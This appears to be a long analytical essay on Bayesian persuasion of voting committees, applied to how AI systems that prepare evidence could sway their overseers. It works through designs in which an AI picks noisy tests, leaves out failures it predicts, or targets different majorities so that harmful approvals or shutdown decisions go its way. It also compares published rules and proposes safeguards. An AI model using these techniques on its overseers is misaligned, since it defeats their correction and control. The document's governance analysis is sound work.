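Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa reported less encouraging results in 2014. Each person in their experiment voted alongside computers that followed a known rule, so nobody had to guess how the others would behave. Even so, between 50% and 80% of people voted against their own interests, depending on how much feedback they got. People could draw the right conclusion from votes they had seen, but when they had to imagine the votes, they still had trouble even with experience and hints.

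A real committee probably contains both kinds of member, so it matters which designs work on each kind. The table assumes that strategic members play the equilibrium described earlier for each design.

| Design | Approval from sincere members | Approval from strategic members |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence, three identical members | 60% | 60% |
| An honest and a partisan economist | 75% | 45% |
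| Five members, one pass more than the quota | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Lenient, middle and strict members (50% prior) | 70% | 70% |
| Recommending approval to all without looking | 0% | 99.3% |
| Eleven members, messages that are nearly always accurate | about 32% | over 93% |

Public evidence works on both people and language models, and so does the design for lenient, middle and strict members. Each yes vote in that design is decisive, so a member's posterior is the same whether or not she considers whether her vote is pivotal.

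The designs with the largest gains depend on members voting on their own results. In the example of the honest and the partisan economist, if each member does this 80% of the time and otherwise votes no, as a strategic member would, the committee approves about 56% of proposals, fewer than with public evidence. If members follow their results only half the time, it approves 26%. This design beats a public test only when members follow their results more than about 84% of the time.

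The design with a 99.3% approval rate is even more fragile, because one sincere member is enough to make it fail. Heese and Lauermann's method for large electorates can work with more sincere voters, but Esponda and Vespa's results suggest that many of the other voters wouldn't reason their way to a yes vote without help. A sender might help by giving members the sound advice to think about when their votes count.

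### What the sender has to compute

The sender has to know how the members would vote and also find the best design. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters: It's Easy to Whisper, It's Hard to Speak Loud*, show that the best design is easy to find with private evidence but can be very hard to find with public evidence. In their model, a voter's payoff depends only on her own vote and the state, so the voters are sincere.

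With private evidence, the sender can plan for each member separately. For each state he chooses the probability that she receives a message in favor of the proposal, and he makes sure that she gains on average by following it. He then correlates the messages to win as often as possible. If $S_{n-m}$ is the sum of the $n-m$ smallest of these probabilities in a state, he can get $k$ yes votes from $n$ members in that state with probability

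$$\min\left\{1,\ \min_{0 \le m < k} \frac{S_{n-m}}{k-m}\right\}$$

To see why, set aside the $m$ members who are most likely to vote yes. They supply at most $m$ votes in any win, so the others must supply at least $k-m$. In the committee of three with a quota of two, each member can receive a pass on 3/7 of the harmful proposals. With $m = 0$ the formula gives (9/7)/2 = 9/14, and with $m = 1$ it gives 6/7. The smaller number, 9/14, is the share of harmful proposals that the partisan economist got the committee to approve.

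All of these conditions are linear, so linear programming finds the best design in time polynomial in the numbers of voters, states and candidates. The method also works when several candidates compete and the one with the most votes wins. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* extends it to elections in which a candidate has to win a majority of districts.

With public evidence, the sender must find a single belief at which enough members vote yes. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that this can be as hard as the known problem of deciding whether some $k$ sets in a collection have at least $q$ elements in common. Their proof turns each element into a state and each set into a voter who votes yes only if she is nearly certain that the true state is in her set. Other voters each favor one particular state, and the quota is just high enough that the sender has to spread the belief evenly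 over $q$ states that all lie in the same $k$ sets.

The sender can sometimes win if the puzzle has a solution, but never if it doesn't. A method that guaranteed him any fixed fraction of his best chance of winning would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution. No fast method can do this for every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether finding a design becomes easier if it only has to be approximately optimal and voters will follow a recommendation slightly against their interests. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, the worst cases still need roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the problem. Ignoring constants, that is about $10^{30}$ steps for a problem of size 1,000. They also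 give a method that takes about this long. It considers only beliefs that are equal mixtures of a small number of states, possibly with repetition, because these come close enough to any other belief.

These results protect a real committee less than they seem to. A committee of nine with a quota of five has only 126 coalitions of that size, so a sender can include one message for each in a linear program and solve it on a laptop. An assembly of 101 members has about $2 \times 10^{29}$ coalitions of 51, too many to list, but the sender may not need to list them. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* cites work by Xu showing that the best public design is easy to compute when the number of states is fixed, under a mild condition. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* finds fast approximate methods if the sender needs slightly less than a majority and voters tolerate small mistakes.

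A sender can also do harm without the best design. In Alonso and Câmara's first example, he only has to notice that ruling out any one of the three states pleases two members.

### Language models as senders and receivers

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested whether language models can do the sender's job. They took 475 claims from collections of human debates and had one model argue for each claim to another, in either a single message or three rounds. The receiver gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The sender's score was the average number of points by which the receiver moved towards the claim. These are the results when the receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta:

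| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The stronger models gained more, mostly when they could reply to the receiver. All the senders date from early 2025 or before, so newer models would probably score higher.

The choice of receiver mattered at least as much. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B, another small model, 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. Even an untrained three-billion-parameter model moved Mistral-7B 1.21 points.

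Cheng and You then trained that three-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for persuading Llama-3.1-8B. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 with Llama, and from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral-7B, which it had not trained against.

Cheng and You interpret the results as broadly in line with Bayesian persuasion, but their game leaves out much of the theory. The sender doesn't announce a design, so it isn't committed to one, and many of the claims are matters of opinion with no known truth. The scores measure how far the receiver moves, not whether the sender's statements are true or the receiver ends up better informed.

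The size of the gains is also a reason for doubt. A Bayesian receiver's belief after hearing from the sender must on average equal her prior belief. If her position rose in seven equal steps as her belief in the claim rose, no sender could therefore move her by a full point on average. Gains of 1.27 and 1.48 points suggest that the receivers were simply persuadable, although uneven steps could account for some of the gains. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational receivers.

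As a check on the model receivers, 45 people read 149 transcripts and judged that the receiver had mostly changed its position in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But these readers were assessing a model's reactions, and nobody was trying to persuade them, so the check gives little evidence of how far a person would have moved.

Other researchers write rationality into the receiver's instructions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a prompt stating that the model is rational, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Such a receiver is useful for testing whether a sender can discover a good design, but it can't show what people would do. The students in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment behaved quite differently.

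In all of these set-ups the sender also moves first and the receiver can only react. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that part of the sender's advantage in the standard model comes from making the first proposal, rather than from knowing more. It predicts that receivers will bargain over the evidence if they know what the sender wants and the sender cannot commit first. A receiver who could refuse a weak test and ask for a better one might do much better than the receivers in these experiments.

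## The case against rules that forbid AI systems only false statements

Reviewers and committees also make decisions about AI systems, such as whether to release a new model or let one run with fewer restrictions. The people or bodies with authority to approve, restrict or stop an AI system are its overseers. Suppose they rely on a falsehood-only rule, which forbids the system to make false statements and forbids nothing else. The results on voting bodies suggest an argument that this rule doesn't protect them:

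1. The rule forbids only false statements.
2. The sender's designs contain no false statements.
3. These designs win approval for proposals that a body would otherwise reject. Under majority rule, they can leave most or all of its members worse off than with no evidence.
4. An AI system that chooses tests or prepares evidence for its overseers is in the sender's position.
5. Therefore, a system can obey the rule and still leave its overseers worse off.

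Some of the designs satisfy the second premise only if the sender says that the proposal passed the test, not that it is beneficial. Heese and Lauermann's design for 11 members occasionally sends a wrong message, so a strict rule might exclude it. Their design for 15 members avoids this problem by using a message with no literal meaning. The public designs that harm a majority are truthful. In Alonso and Câmara's example with three members, for instance, the sender says "not c" only when the state is not c.

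### What the rules in force forbid

In *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for governing what AI systems say, Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested a standard against negligent falsehoods, meaning false statements that a system could reasonably have avoided. They thought this would be easier to assess than a ban on lying, which depends on the speaker's intentions. A sender who announces a noisy test and reports its result would meet the standard.

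The rules that AI developers now publish forbid much more than false statements. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a model may not by default mislead users, developers or third parties, either by saying something untrue or by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The sender who secretly ran the noisy test up to three times and showed the reviewer only a pass would break this rule.

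OpenAI also comes close to regulating the choice of test. Unless explicitly instructed to do so, a model may not "covertly pursue goals in a way that materially influences tool choices" without disclosure and consent. It also may not steer users towards an agenda of its own, for instance by concealing relevant facts. Another rule, which no developer or user can override, limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions and the Model Spec. A model that chose a noisy test because it wanted a proposal approved for its own reasons would break this rule, even if it announced the test.

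The rule against other objectives doesn't apply if the goal comes from someone else. If a company instructs a model to win an outside board's approval for a product, the goal follows from the instructions, and OpenAI permits most persuasion on request. Explicit instructions can override the default against misleading people, although using a model's output to mislead others may break OpenAI's usage policies. The model wouldn't need that override to choose a weak test and announce it.

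Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have, is stricter. Under it, Claude should never try to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis". Mary's remark that Valentino had been sick for two weeks would break this rule. But Anthropic lists "sharing evidence" and "providing demonstrations" among the legitimate ways to influence people, and the sender uses only evidence.

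An announced design doesn't fit Anthropic's definitions of deception and manipulation either. Deception is an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if she understood what was happening. After the proposal passes the test, the lone reviewer rightly believes that it has a 50% chance of being beneficial. Manipulation is influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, but the sender's test persuades the reviewer only because she reasons correctly.

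Two other passages come closer. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to secretly withhold effort on assigned tasks, so Claude couldn't quietly run a less accurate test if overseers asked for the most accurate one available. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude expects a person to be upset on learning how it tried to influence them. The members of Alonso and Câmara's first committee, who each lose 0.3 on average, might well be upset, but they know the full design from the start.

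Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, which adds that the European Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the system must also aim to distort people's behavior materially or have that effect, and that significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. The ban therefore doesn't cover a falsehood that neither causes significant harm nor is reasonably likely to, but it may cover a manipulative technique even if every statement is true. It applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

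An announced evidence design is probably outside the ban as well. The Act covers a technique only if it distorts behavior by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, and members who see the result of a public test know more than members who see nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum also reads the provision as aimed at manipulation that people don't notice, whereas the sender's design is public. A committee could reply that the noisy test left it less informed than the perfect test would have. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't specify which comparison applies.

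The table shows how the rules seem to apply to the sender's possible conduct:

| What the system does | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a falsehood | Forbidden by default | Forbidden | Banned if manipulative and seriously harmful |
| Hides failed tests | Forbidden by default | Forbidden | Banned if manipulative and seriously harmful |
| Secretly picks a weak test for its own ends | Forbidden | Forbidden | Perhaps banned if seriously harmful |
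| Openly picks a weak test for its own ends | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Openly picks a weak test because a client wants approval | Probably allowed | Depends on the expected harm | Probably allowed |

None of these rules forbids only false statements, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. But it still works if its first premise also covers misleading omissions and hidden goals, since the announced designs contain none of these either. The developers' rules do restrict the system's own motives, but that protects overseers only if the system really has no motives of its own and nobody else has given it the task of winning approval.

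### What the overseers would have had otherwise

A lone overseer who understands the evidence does no worse, on average, than with no evidence, and neither does any member of a body that decides unanimously. If a rule that forbids only false statements is meant just to keep decision-makers from doing worse than they would with no evidence, the argument against it applies only to bodies that can act without unanimity. But such a rule doesn't ensure that even a lone overseer does as well as they would with the best evidence available.

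The next table compares average payoffs per proposal under the two baselines in some of the earlier examples. In the first two rows, approving a beneficial proposal is worth 1, approving a harmful one is worth −1, and rejecting either is worth 0.

| Who decides | No evidence | Sender's evidence | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone reviewer, 30% prior | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Five members, quota of three, private evidence | 0 | −0.075 | +0.30 |
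| Three members, majority, one winner in each state | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Member A, good, mediocre and bad proposals, majority | 0 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Member A, the same proposals, unanimity | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Three members, majority, sound proposals or one of three flaws | 0 | −0.26 | +0.10 |

When each state has one winner and two losers, members do no better with full evidence than with none, so the sender's evidence harms them compared with either. The choice of baseline matters most for a lone reviewer and for bodies that decide by unanimous vote. They lose nothing compared with having no evidence, but a great deal compared with having full evidence.

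The usual argument for the no-evidence baseline is that the sender doesn't owe anyone a study. A company that applies to a regulator could have kept its product to itself, so the regulator has little to complain about if the company honestly reports a study that leaves her no worse off. This argument is reasonable when the sender is an outsider who wants something, but much less convincing when the sender works for the overseer. If an overseer asked an employee to test a proposal and he deliberately chose the test most likely to win her approval, she would think he had failed to do his job, even if he told her which test he had used.

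In their documents, OpenAI compares its assistant to "a conscientious employee", and Anthropic compares Claude to experienced senior professionals whom others trust to use their judgment. An overseer can reasonably expect a system in this role to do more than avoid harm. When a company uses the same system to apply to a regulator, the system is working for the applicant, and a standard that only requires it to avoid harm is easier to defend.

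The no-evidence baseline also assumes that the overseer would have no evidence without the AI system. Suppose her staff used to run a test that passed every beneficial proposal and 20% of the harmful ones. Out of 100 proposals, she approved 30 beneficial and 14 harmful ones, so she judged 86 correctly. An AI system then takes over the testing and chooses the noisy test from the approval example. She now judges 70 correctly. The system has made no false statement, and she is no worse off than with no evidence, but she makes 16 more mistakes than before. If her staff kept running their own test, the system couldn't get more than 14 harmful proposals approved, because she would reject every proposal that failed the staff's test.

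Even an overseer who loses nothing herself may make decisions that harm other people. Suppose she must decide which of 100 AI systems to shut down, and 60 of them are dangerous. She considers it equally bad to shut down a safe system and to leave a dangerous one running, so with no evidence she shuts them all down and is right about 60. If whoever prepares the evidence wants the systems to keep running, the best test for this purpose clears every safe system and just under two thirds of the dangerous ones. She then leaves about 80 systems running, about 40 of them dangerous. She is still right about 60, but the public is exposed to about 40 dangerous systems that she would have shut down without the test.

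### Overseers who misread the evidence

A lone overseer is guaranteed to do no worse with evidence than without it only if she knows how the evidence is generated and updates correctly. Suppose the system's documentation accurately describes a test that passes every beneficial proposal and 60% of the harmful ones, but she misreads it and thinks the test passes only 3/7 of the harmful ones. Out of every 100 proposals, she then approves 30 beneficial and 42 harmful ones, so she judges 58 correctly, compared with 70 if she had no evidence.

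This objection therefore strengthens the argument. The results about voting are surprising because they show that even perfectly rational members who understand the design can lose. If the members are less rational, the rule protects them less, unless they err by demanding too much evidence, and a lone overseer can lose too. Most receivers in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment fell short of the Bayesian ideal with just two colors of ball to consider, and a battery of tests for an AI system has far more error rates to track.

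Developers have begun to address long explanations, though not test design. When a model's advice or actions have side effects too extensive to list briefly, OpenAI wants the model to summarize the key points and offer a detailed audit trail on request. An overseer would still have to work out what the error rates imply.

### Whether the rule is better than no rule

A rule that forbids only false statements can leave a majority of overseers worse off than no rule at all. Suppose the committee that judges good, mediocre and bad proposals knows which test the sender has run, but only he sees the result. Like the lone reviewer, the members ignore his reports if he is allowed to lie, but can believe them under the rule. As a result, A and B lose on average, and only C gains.

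This is a theoretical possibility, and the experimental evidence is against it. In experiments by Fréchette and colleagues, a ban on false statements helped receivers, largely because many senders failed to use silence to their advantage. Such failures would offer little protection against an AI system that has had thousands of practice rounds and is rewarded for winning.

Nobody knows how often real oversight bodies resemble the committees in the theory. Targeting different majorities with public evidence requires at least three relevant states and members who weigh them differently, conditions that seem common enough. One member of a safety board might worry mainly about cyberattacks, another about privacy and a third about cost. But the sender must also know the members' preferences well and face no opponent with accurate tests. The sender experiments described earlier had one receiver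 at a time, so they don't show how well people or AI systems can target majorities.

### AI systems that prepare evidence

The claim that AI systems are in the sender's position is partly about the work they do, and there is clear evidence that this work includes preparing evaluations for developers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the conversations and the rubrics, short notes on what counts as compliance in each case. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the answers.

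The grader scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and an answer counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7. The pass mark is the kind of choice a sender makes in Bayesian persuasion. If a 5 had also counted, every model's compliance rate would have been the same or higher. The reported rates range from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

GPT-5 Thinking therefore graded its own answers and scored highest, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. It may follow the Model Spec best, but the overall scores can't rule out that a grader prefers answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe did compare the grading with human judgment in another way. For each conversation, they wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and investigated any disagreement with the rubric's verdict.

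These models had less control over the tests than a sender has over its evidence. At least one researcher reviewed every conversation to check that it was realistic and tested the right clause, and people also checked every rubric. Guo and Wolfe report no case of a model slanting the tests, but they weren't looking for one. They also warn that the absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously", because the tests aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises. The tests complement others that OpenAI uses to inform decisions about releasing models.

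Checking test questions one by one may not reveal how someone selected them. Suppose there are 1,000 suitable questions and a model would fail 200 of them. A test of 600 questions could show a success rate anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on which questions it included, and a reviewer could find nothing wrong with any single question. A rule that forbids only false statements would allow someone who could predict the failures to leave them out. OpenAI's rule against withholding important information would forbid this if the model knew that the selection was unrepresentative.

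The rules may not cover every system that does this work. Anthropic writes that its constitution is for its mainline, general-access models and that some models built for specialized uses don't fully fit it. The published evaluations that Guo and Wolfe describe cover only text conversations. OpenAI uses other, internal evaluations for agentic settings, where a model takes actions and uses tools. The public scores therefore give little evidence about whether a model obeys the rule on covert goals and tool choices, which is the rule most relevant to choosing a test.

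AI systems also contribute to the rules. According to Anthropic, several Claude models helped create the constitution. The company also hopes that Claude will come to see itself as an exceptional alignment researcher, someone who studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. A model that did such research would often choose the experiments as well as run them, so it would be closer to the sender's position than a model that drafts test questions for people to check.

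Cheng and You's experiments don't show how a model would choose tests for an oversight body, because their models argued for claims instead. The argument against rules that forbid only false statements doesn't depend on a recorded case, since it concerns what a system could do without breaking those rules. Recorded cases would matter more for deciding how urgent the problem is.

### Systems that don't favor approval

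An AI system is in the sender's position only if it does the sender's work and also favors approval, meaning that its training or instructions lead it to choose tests that win approval more often. If it favors whatever is best for the overseer, it will run the perfect test, and she will do as well as possible.

In the approval example, a small bias is as bad as a large one. Suppose a system values a beneficial approval at 100 and a harmful approval at 1. It cares almost entirely about good outcomes but still gains a little from each harmful approval, so its best test is the same noisy one that a sender who cared only about approval would choose. If it valued a harmful approval at −1 instead, it would choose the perfect test. The choice depends on whether the system values harmful approvals above or below zero. A developer could therefore solve the problem by making that value even slightly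 negative, but would have to get the sign right.

The bias could come from instructions, such as those of a company that wants a product approved, or from training. If a developer rewarded a system whenever reviewers accepted its work, the system might learn to favor acceptance, much as Cheng and You's small model learned to persuade without being told to. Under OpenAI's rule against other objectives, a model shouldn't have this bias. But a rule about goals is harder to check than a rule about statements, because an overseer can compare a statement with the facts but can't see a goal directly.

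A system may also favor rejection, for example of a proposal to restrict it. It is then in the position of the opponent who defeats a proposal that every member would have approved without evidence. A rule against false statements doesn't stop this either.

### Systems that aren't bound to a procedure

Many of the designs also require the sender to commit to a test and report its result faithfully. An AI system could break this commitment by running a test many times and reporting only the results that suit it. But it may be easier to hold to the commitment than a person, because a developer can log every test it runs and repeat the procedure to check the results.

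Binding the system helps a lone overseer, because the system can no longer repeat a test in secret and hide the failures. Binding can harm the committee that judges good, mediocre and bad proposals. On that committee, A does better with an unbound sender who can make only checkable true statements, unless he can distinguish many kinds of bad proposal. In the committee where each state has one winner and two losers, logging the system's tests would make no difference, because the system has no reason to misreport them.

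## What a rule would have to forbid instead

Logging an AI system's tests keeps its reports honest, but the sender in most of these examples gets his way earlier, when he chooses the test. A rule that protects overseers may therefore have to cover that choice. Four of the earlier designs are useful for comparing possible rules:

- The noisy test gets the lone reviewer to approve 60% of proposals when only 30% are beneficial.
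- The rotating majority wins every vote by ruling out one of three states, which persuades a different pair of members each time.
- The two economists, one honest and one partisan, get three sincere members to approve 75% of proposals.
- The blind recommendation goes to all three members on 99% of proposals, although the sender hasn't examined them, and strategic members approve 99.3%.

The table shows whether each rule permits each design. The percentage is the sender's approval rate under that design or, if the rule forbids it, under the sender's best remaining design. The last two rows assume that a perfect test exists and that the rule leads someone to run it.

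| Rule | Noisy test | Rotating majority | Two economists | Blind recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false statements | Allowed, 60% | Allowed, 100% | Allowed, 75% | Allowed, 99.3% |
| No misleading statements | Allowed, 60% | Allowed, 100% | Allowed, 75% | Allowed, 99.3% |
| Report everything known | Allowed, 60% | Allowed, 100% | Forbidden, 60% | Forbidden, 60% |
| Same evidence for every member | Allowed, 60% | Allowed, 100% | Forbidden, 60% | Forbidden, 60% |
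| The body or an independent party chooses the tests | Forbidden, 30% | Forbidden, 0% | Forbidden, 30% | Forbidden, 30% |
| No choosing evidence by its effect on approval | Forbidden, 30% | Forbidden, 0% | Forbidden, 30% | Forbidden, 30% |

### Rules about statements

None of the four designs requires a false statement, so a ban on falsehoods would not prevent them. Such a ban is easy to enforce, since enforcers only have to compare what the sender said with the facts. It deprives members of almost no useful information, although it also forbids honest mistakes unless it makes an exception for them.

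A ban on misleading statements also permits the designs, because nobody ends up with a false belief. Even a member who receives the blind recommendation correctly believes that the proposal has about a 30% chance of being beneficial, and she votes yes anyway. The ban does stop the sender from hiding failed tests. An enforcer has to find out what the members believed as well as what the sender told them, and an honest summary that a busy member misreads might count as a violation.

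A stricter rule could treat evidence as misleading whenever the sender could have provided something more accurate. The noisy test would then break the rule, but so would nearly every study. A drug trial with 1,000 patients would be misleading because a trial with 10,000 would have been more accurate.

### Defining manipulation by method or by effect

Researchers who study manipulation by AI systems mostly define it by its method. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", and treats deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. The sender's designs don't fit this definition, and the blind recommendation even depends on members reasoning carefully about when their votes count.

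Other definitions emphasize secrecy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, in contrast to rational persuasion by honest argument. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also describes manipulation as often covert. The sender announces his whole design, so these definitions don't cover him as long as the members understand it.

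*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that measures manipulation by language models in long conversations, lists 15 tactics, including appealing to outside authority to make a position seem unchallengeable and flatly denying facts that the user has stated. Enforcers can look for most of these tactics in a transcript, so a list is easier to apply than a general definition. But a sender who reports the result of an announced test does not need such tactics.

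A rule could instead define manipulation by its effect and forbid evidence that leaves the members worse off on average than no evidence would. This would forbid three of the four designs. The rotating majority leaves each member 0.3 worse off on average. The committee decides correctly on 55 proposals in 100 with the two economists and 31 with the blind recommendation, compared with 70 if it rejects everything. The rule would permit the noisy test, since the lone reviewer decides correctly on 70 proposals in 100 with or without it.

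This rule can also forbid the sender from revealing the whole truth. Suppose there are three equally likely states. In each state, a proposal would make a different member lose 3 points and the other two gain 1 each. With no evidence, each member expects to lose a third of a point, so all three vote no. If the sender reveals the true state, the two members who gain will always pass the proposal, and each member then loses a third of a point on average. The harm comes from majority rule, since the proposal would never pass under unanimity. To apply the rule, enforcers would also need to know what every member would gain or lose in every state.

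### Reporting everything the sender knows

In the basic model, the sender doesn't know whether a proposal is beneficial. He has already reported his test's result and announced its error rates, so a duty to report everything he knows changes nothing for the lone reviewer. It only enforces the sender's commitment, which helps the sender.

The duty has more effect on private evidence. The sender knows what he sent to each member, so he would have to tell each of them what he sent the others, which has the same effect as members pooling their messages. He would then win less often with either private design than with public evidence, so he would switch to public evidence and win 60% of the time.

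He could get around the duty by having the economists report directly to the members, so that he never sees their findings. He can also avoid learning whether a proposal is harmful. Suppose his laboratory runs a perfect test, tells him the result, and then passes 3/7 of the harmful proposals at random. Under the duty, he would have to report the perfect result, and his approval rate would fall to 30%. If the laboratory adds the errors before telling him anything, he has only a pass or a fail to report, and his approval rate stays at 60%.

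The same applies to the rotating majority. A sender who learns that the state is a would have to say so, and the two losers would vote the proposal down. If his instrument has three possible readings, "not a", "not b" and "not c", he can report everything he knows and still win every vote. The duty to disclose works well for things the sender can't avoid learning, but it gives him a reason to learn as little as possible.

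To close this gap, the duty would have to cover which investigation he runs, for example by requiring the most accurate test available. Enforcers would then need to know which tests he could have run and what each would have cost. Logs can't show this because they contain only the tests he ran. Such a duty would also restrict honest testers who choose a less accurate test to save time or money. If a perfect test takes a year and a noisy one takes a week, an overseer might sensibly prefer the noisy one.

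Pre-registration makes the narrower duty easier to enforce. Researchers record their procedure before they see any results, so outsiders can check whether they changed the analysis or left out results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for independent audits of leading AI developers, with the questions, metrics and criteria for success set in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-eval, a proposed protocol for pre-registering and reporting AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what developers publish about evaluations in their model reports.

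*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) takes pre-registration further to reduce p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. In March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds, along with criteria for which future models would count. They then ran the protocol on six models that didn't exist when they registered it, so they couldn't have tried it on those models first.

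Registration would stop the sender who secretly ran the noisy test up to three times. It wouldn't stop him from registering a single noisy test, because he only needs to know how often the test passes harmful proposals, not what the result will be. If nobody else can see his results, registration even helps him by making his reports credible.

### Showing every member the same evidence

A same-evidence rule covers the economists who report directly to members, whom the duty to report may miss. It is also fairly easy to enforce. Enforcers have to see every message to every member, but they don't have to judge whether the messages are accurate or know what the sender knew.

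Even if the sender announced all his blind recommendations publicly, following them could still be an equilibrium, as Heese and Lauermann point out. Each member would see that the others will pass the proposal without her, so she would neither gain nor lose by voting yes. The 60% in the table therefore depends on the assumption that she votes for whatever she expects to be better.

The rule would not prevent the rotating majority, whose evidence is already public, but it would largely stop the sender in a large electorate where the jury theorem applies.

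The rule would also forbid some harmless conduct, such as answering one member's question in private or giving a security specialist a report that her colleagues couldn't follow. The sender could usually comply by copying everyone in. The rule does more harm if members benefit from seeing different things. Bardhi and Guo's information guard, for example, could lose her whole gain from each member seeing evidence only about her own aspect of the project.

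### Letting someone else choose the tests

The lone reviewer would choose the perfect test if she could, and so would the committee of three that faces the economists or the blind recommendation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for governing advanced AI, would give regulators a similar power. If existing tests don't show that a model is acceptably safe, regulators could require the company to run more tests before they authorize its release.

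In the rotating majority, all three members prefer the perfect test to the sender's before any evidence arrives. But once the sender announces "not c", A and B want to approve the proposal. They would vote against ordering another test, because it would defeat the proposal by revealing which of them loses. The power to order tests therefore protects the members only if they use it before the first result or if any single member can use it.

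The overseers' own tests may be worse than the sender's. Suppose the best test the reviewer can arrange passes 80% of beneficial proposals and 20% of harmful ones. Out of 100 proposals, she approves the 38 that pass, 24 of them beneficial, and decides 80 correctly, compared with 70 under the sender's test. She can safely let the sender run his own test on the proposals that fail. He would get 12 more approved, six beneficial and six harmful, and she would still decide 80 correctly. A voting body couldn't safely allow this, because the sender could use the extra test to target different majorities.

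Overseers often lack the expertise to choose tests and would have to rely on evaluators. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluation by developers themselves, by contractors, and by independent third parties. Even independent evaluators may need the developer's cooperation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that they need access to a model and permission to test it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations, partly because the company promised outside evaluation only when it considered it necessary.

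An honest evaluator can still serve the sender if he chooses her, as with the endorser in Alonso and Câmara's model. In the earlier example, 30 of a hundred kinds of proposal are beneficial. Suppose that many evaluators can recognize the kind and that each recommends approval by her own standard. The sender hires one who sincerely favors all 30 beneficial kinds and 30 of the 70 harmful ones, and who would give anyone the same advice. The reviewer knows this evaluator's standard, so a recommendation leaves the reviewer 50% sure that the proposal is beneficial, and she approves 60% of proposals.

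Brundage and colleagues warn that allowing companies to choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They think payment that doesn't depend on the findings isn't enough, because auditors may still expect favorable findings to bring them more work. They want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria for success instead of checking the ones the company chose.

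Enforcers can check who appointed and paid an evaluator much more easily than a sender's motives. But a rule that takes the choice away from developers also restricts honest ones, who may know best which test would expose a weakness in their own system. Outsiders need confidential information to do the job well, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that few people have the technical expertise. An independent evaluator who insists on full evidence could also do harm in the example where two members gain 1 and the third loses 3, and where the members would choose to have no test.

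### Forbidding the sender's reason for choosing

A rule against choosing evidence by its effect on approval forbids all four designs. The sender lets harmful proposals pass, withholds the true state, has the partisan economist report to two members, and looks at only 1% of proposals because these choices win votes.

The same rule would forbid most advocacy. A defense lawyer calls the witnesses who help her client, and a company that is sure of its product may pay for a rigorous trial because it expects the product to do well. The rule would also forbid what both senders did in the earlier example of two opposed senders, where each chose evidence purely for its effect on the decision and the reviewer learned the truth as a result.

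A sender who can't choose evidence to win might stop providing any. In the four examples, the members would lose nothing, because they do at least as well by rejecting everything as they do with the sender's design. Other bodies would lose a great deal. Under unanimity, the committee whose members need a 50%, a 60% and a 90% chance of benefit decides correctly on about 97 proposals in 100, using evidence that the sender chose only to win. Without that evidence, it would decide correctly on about 70.

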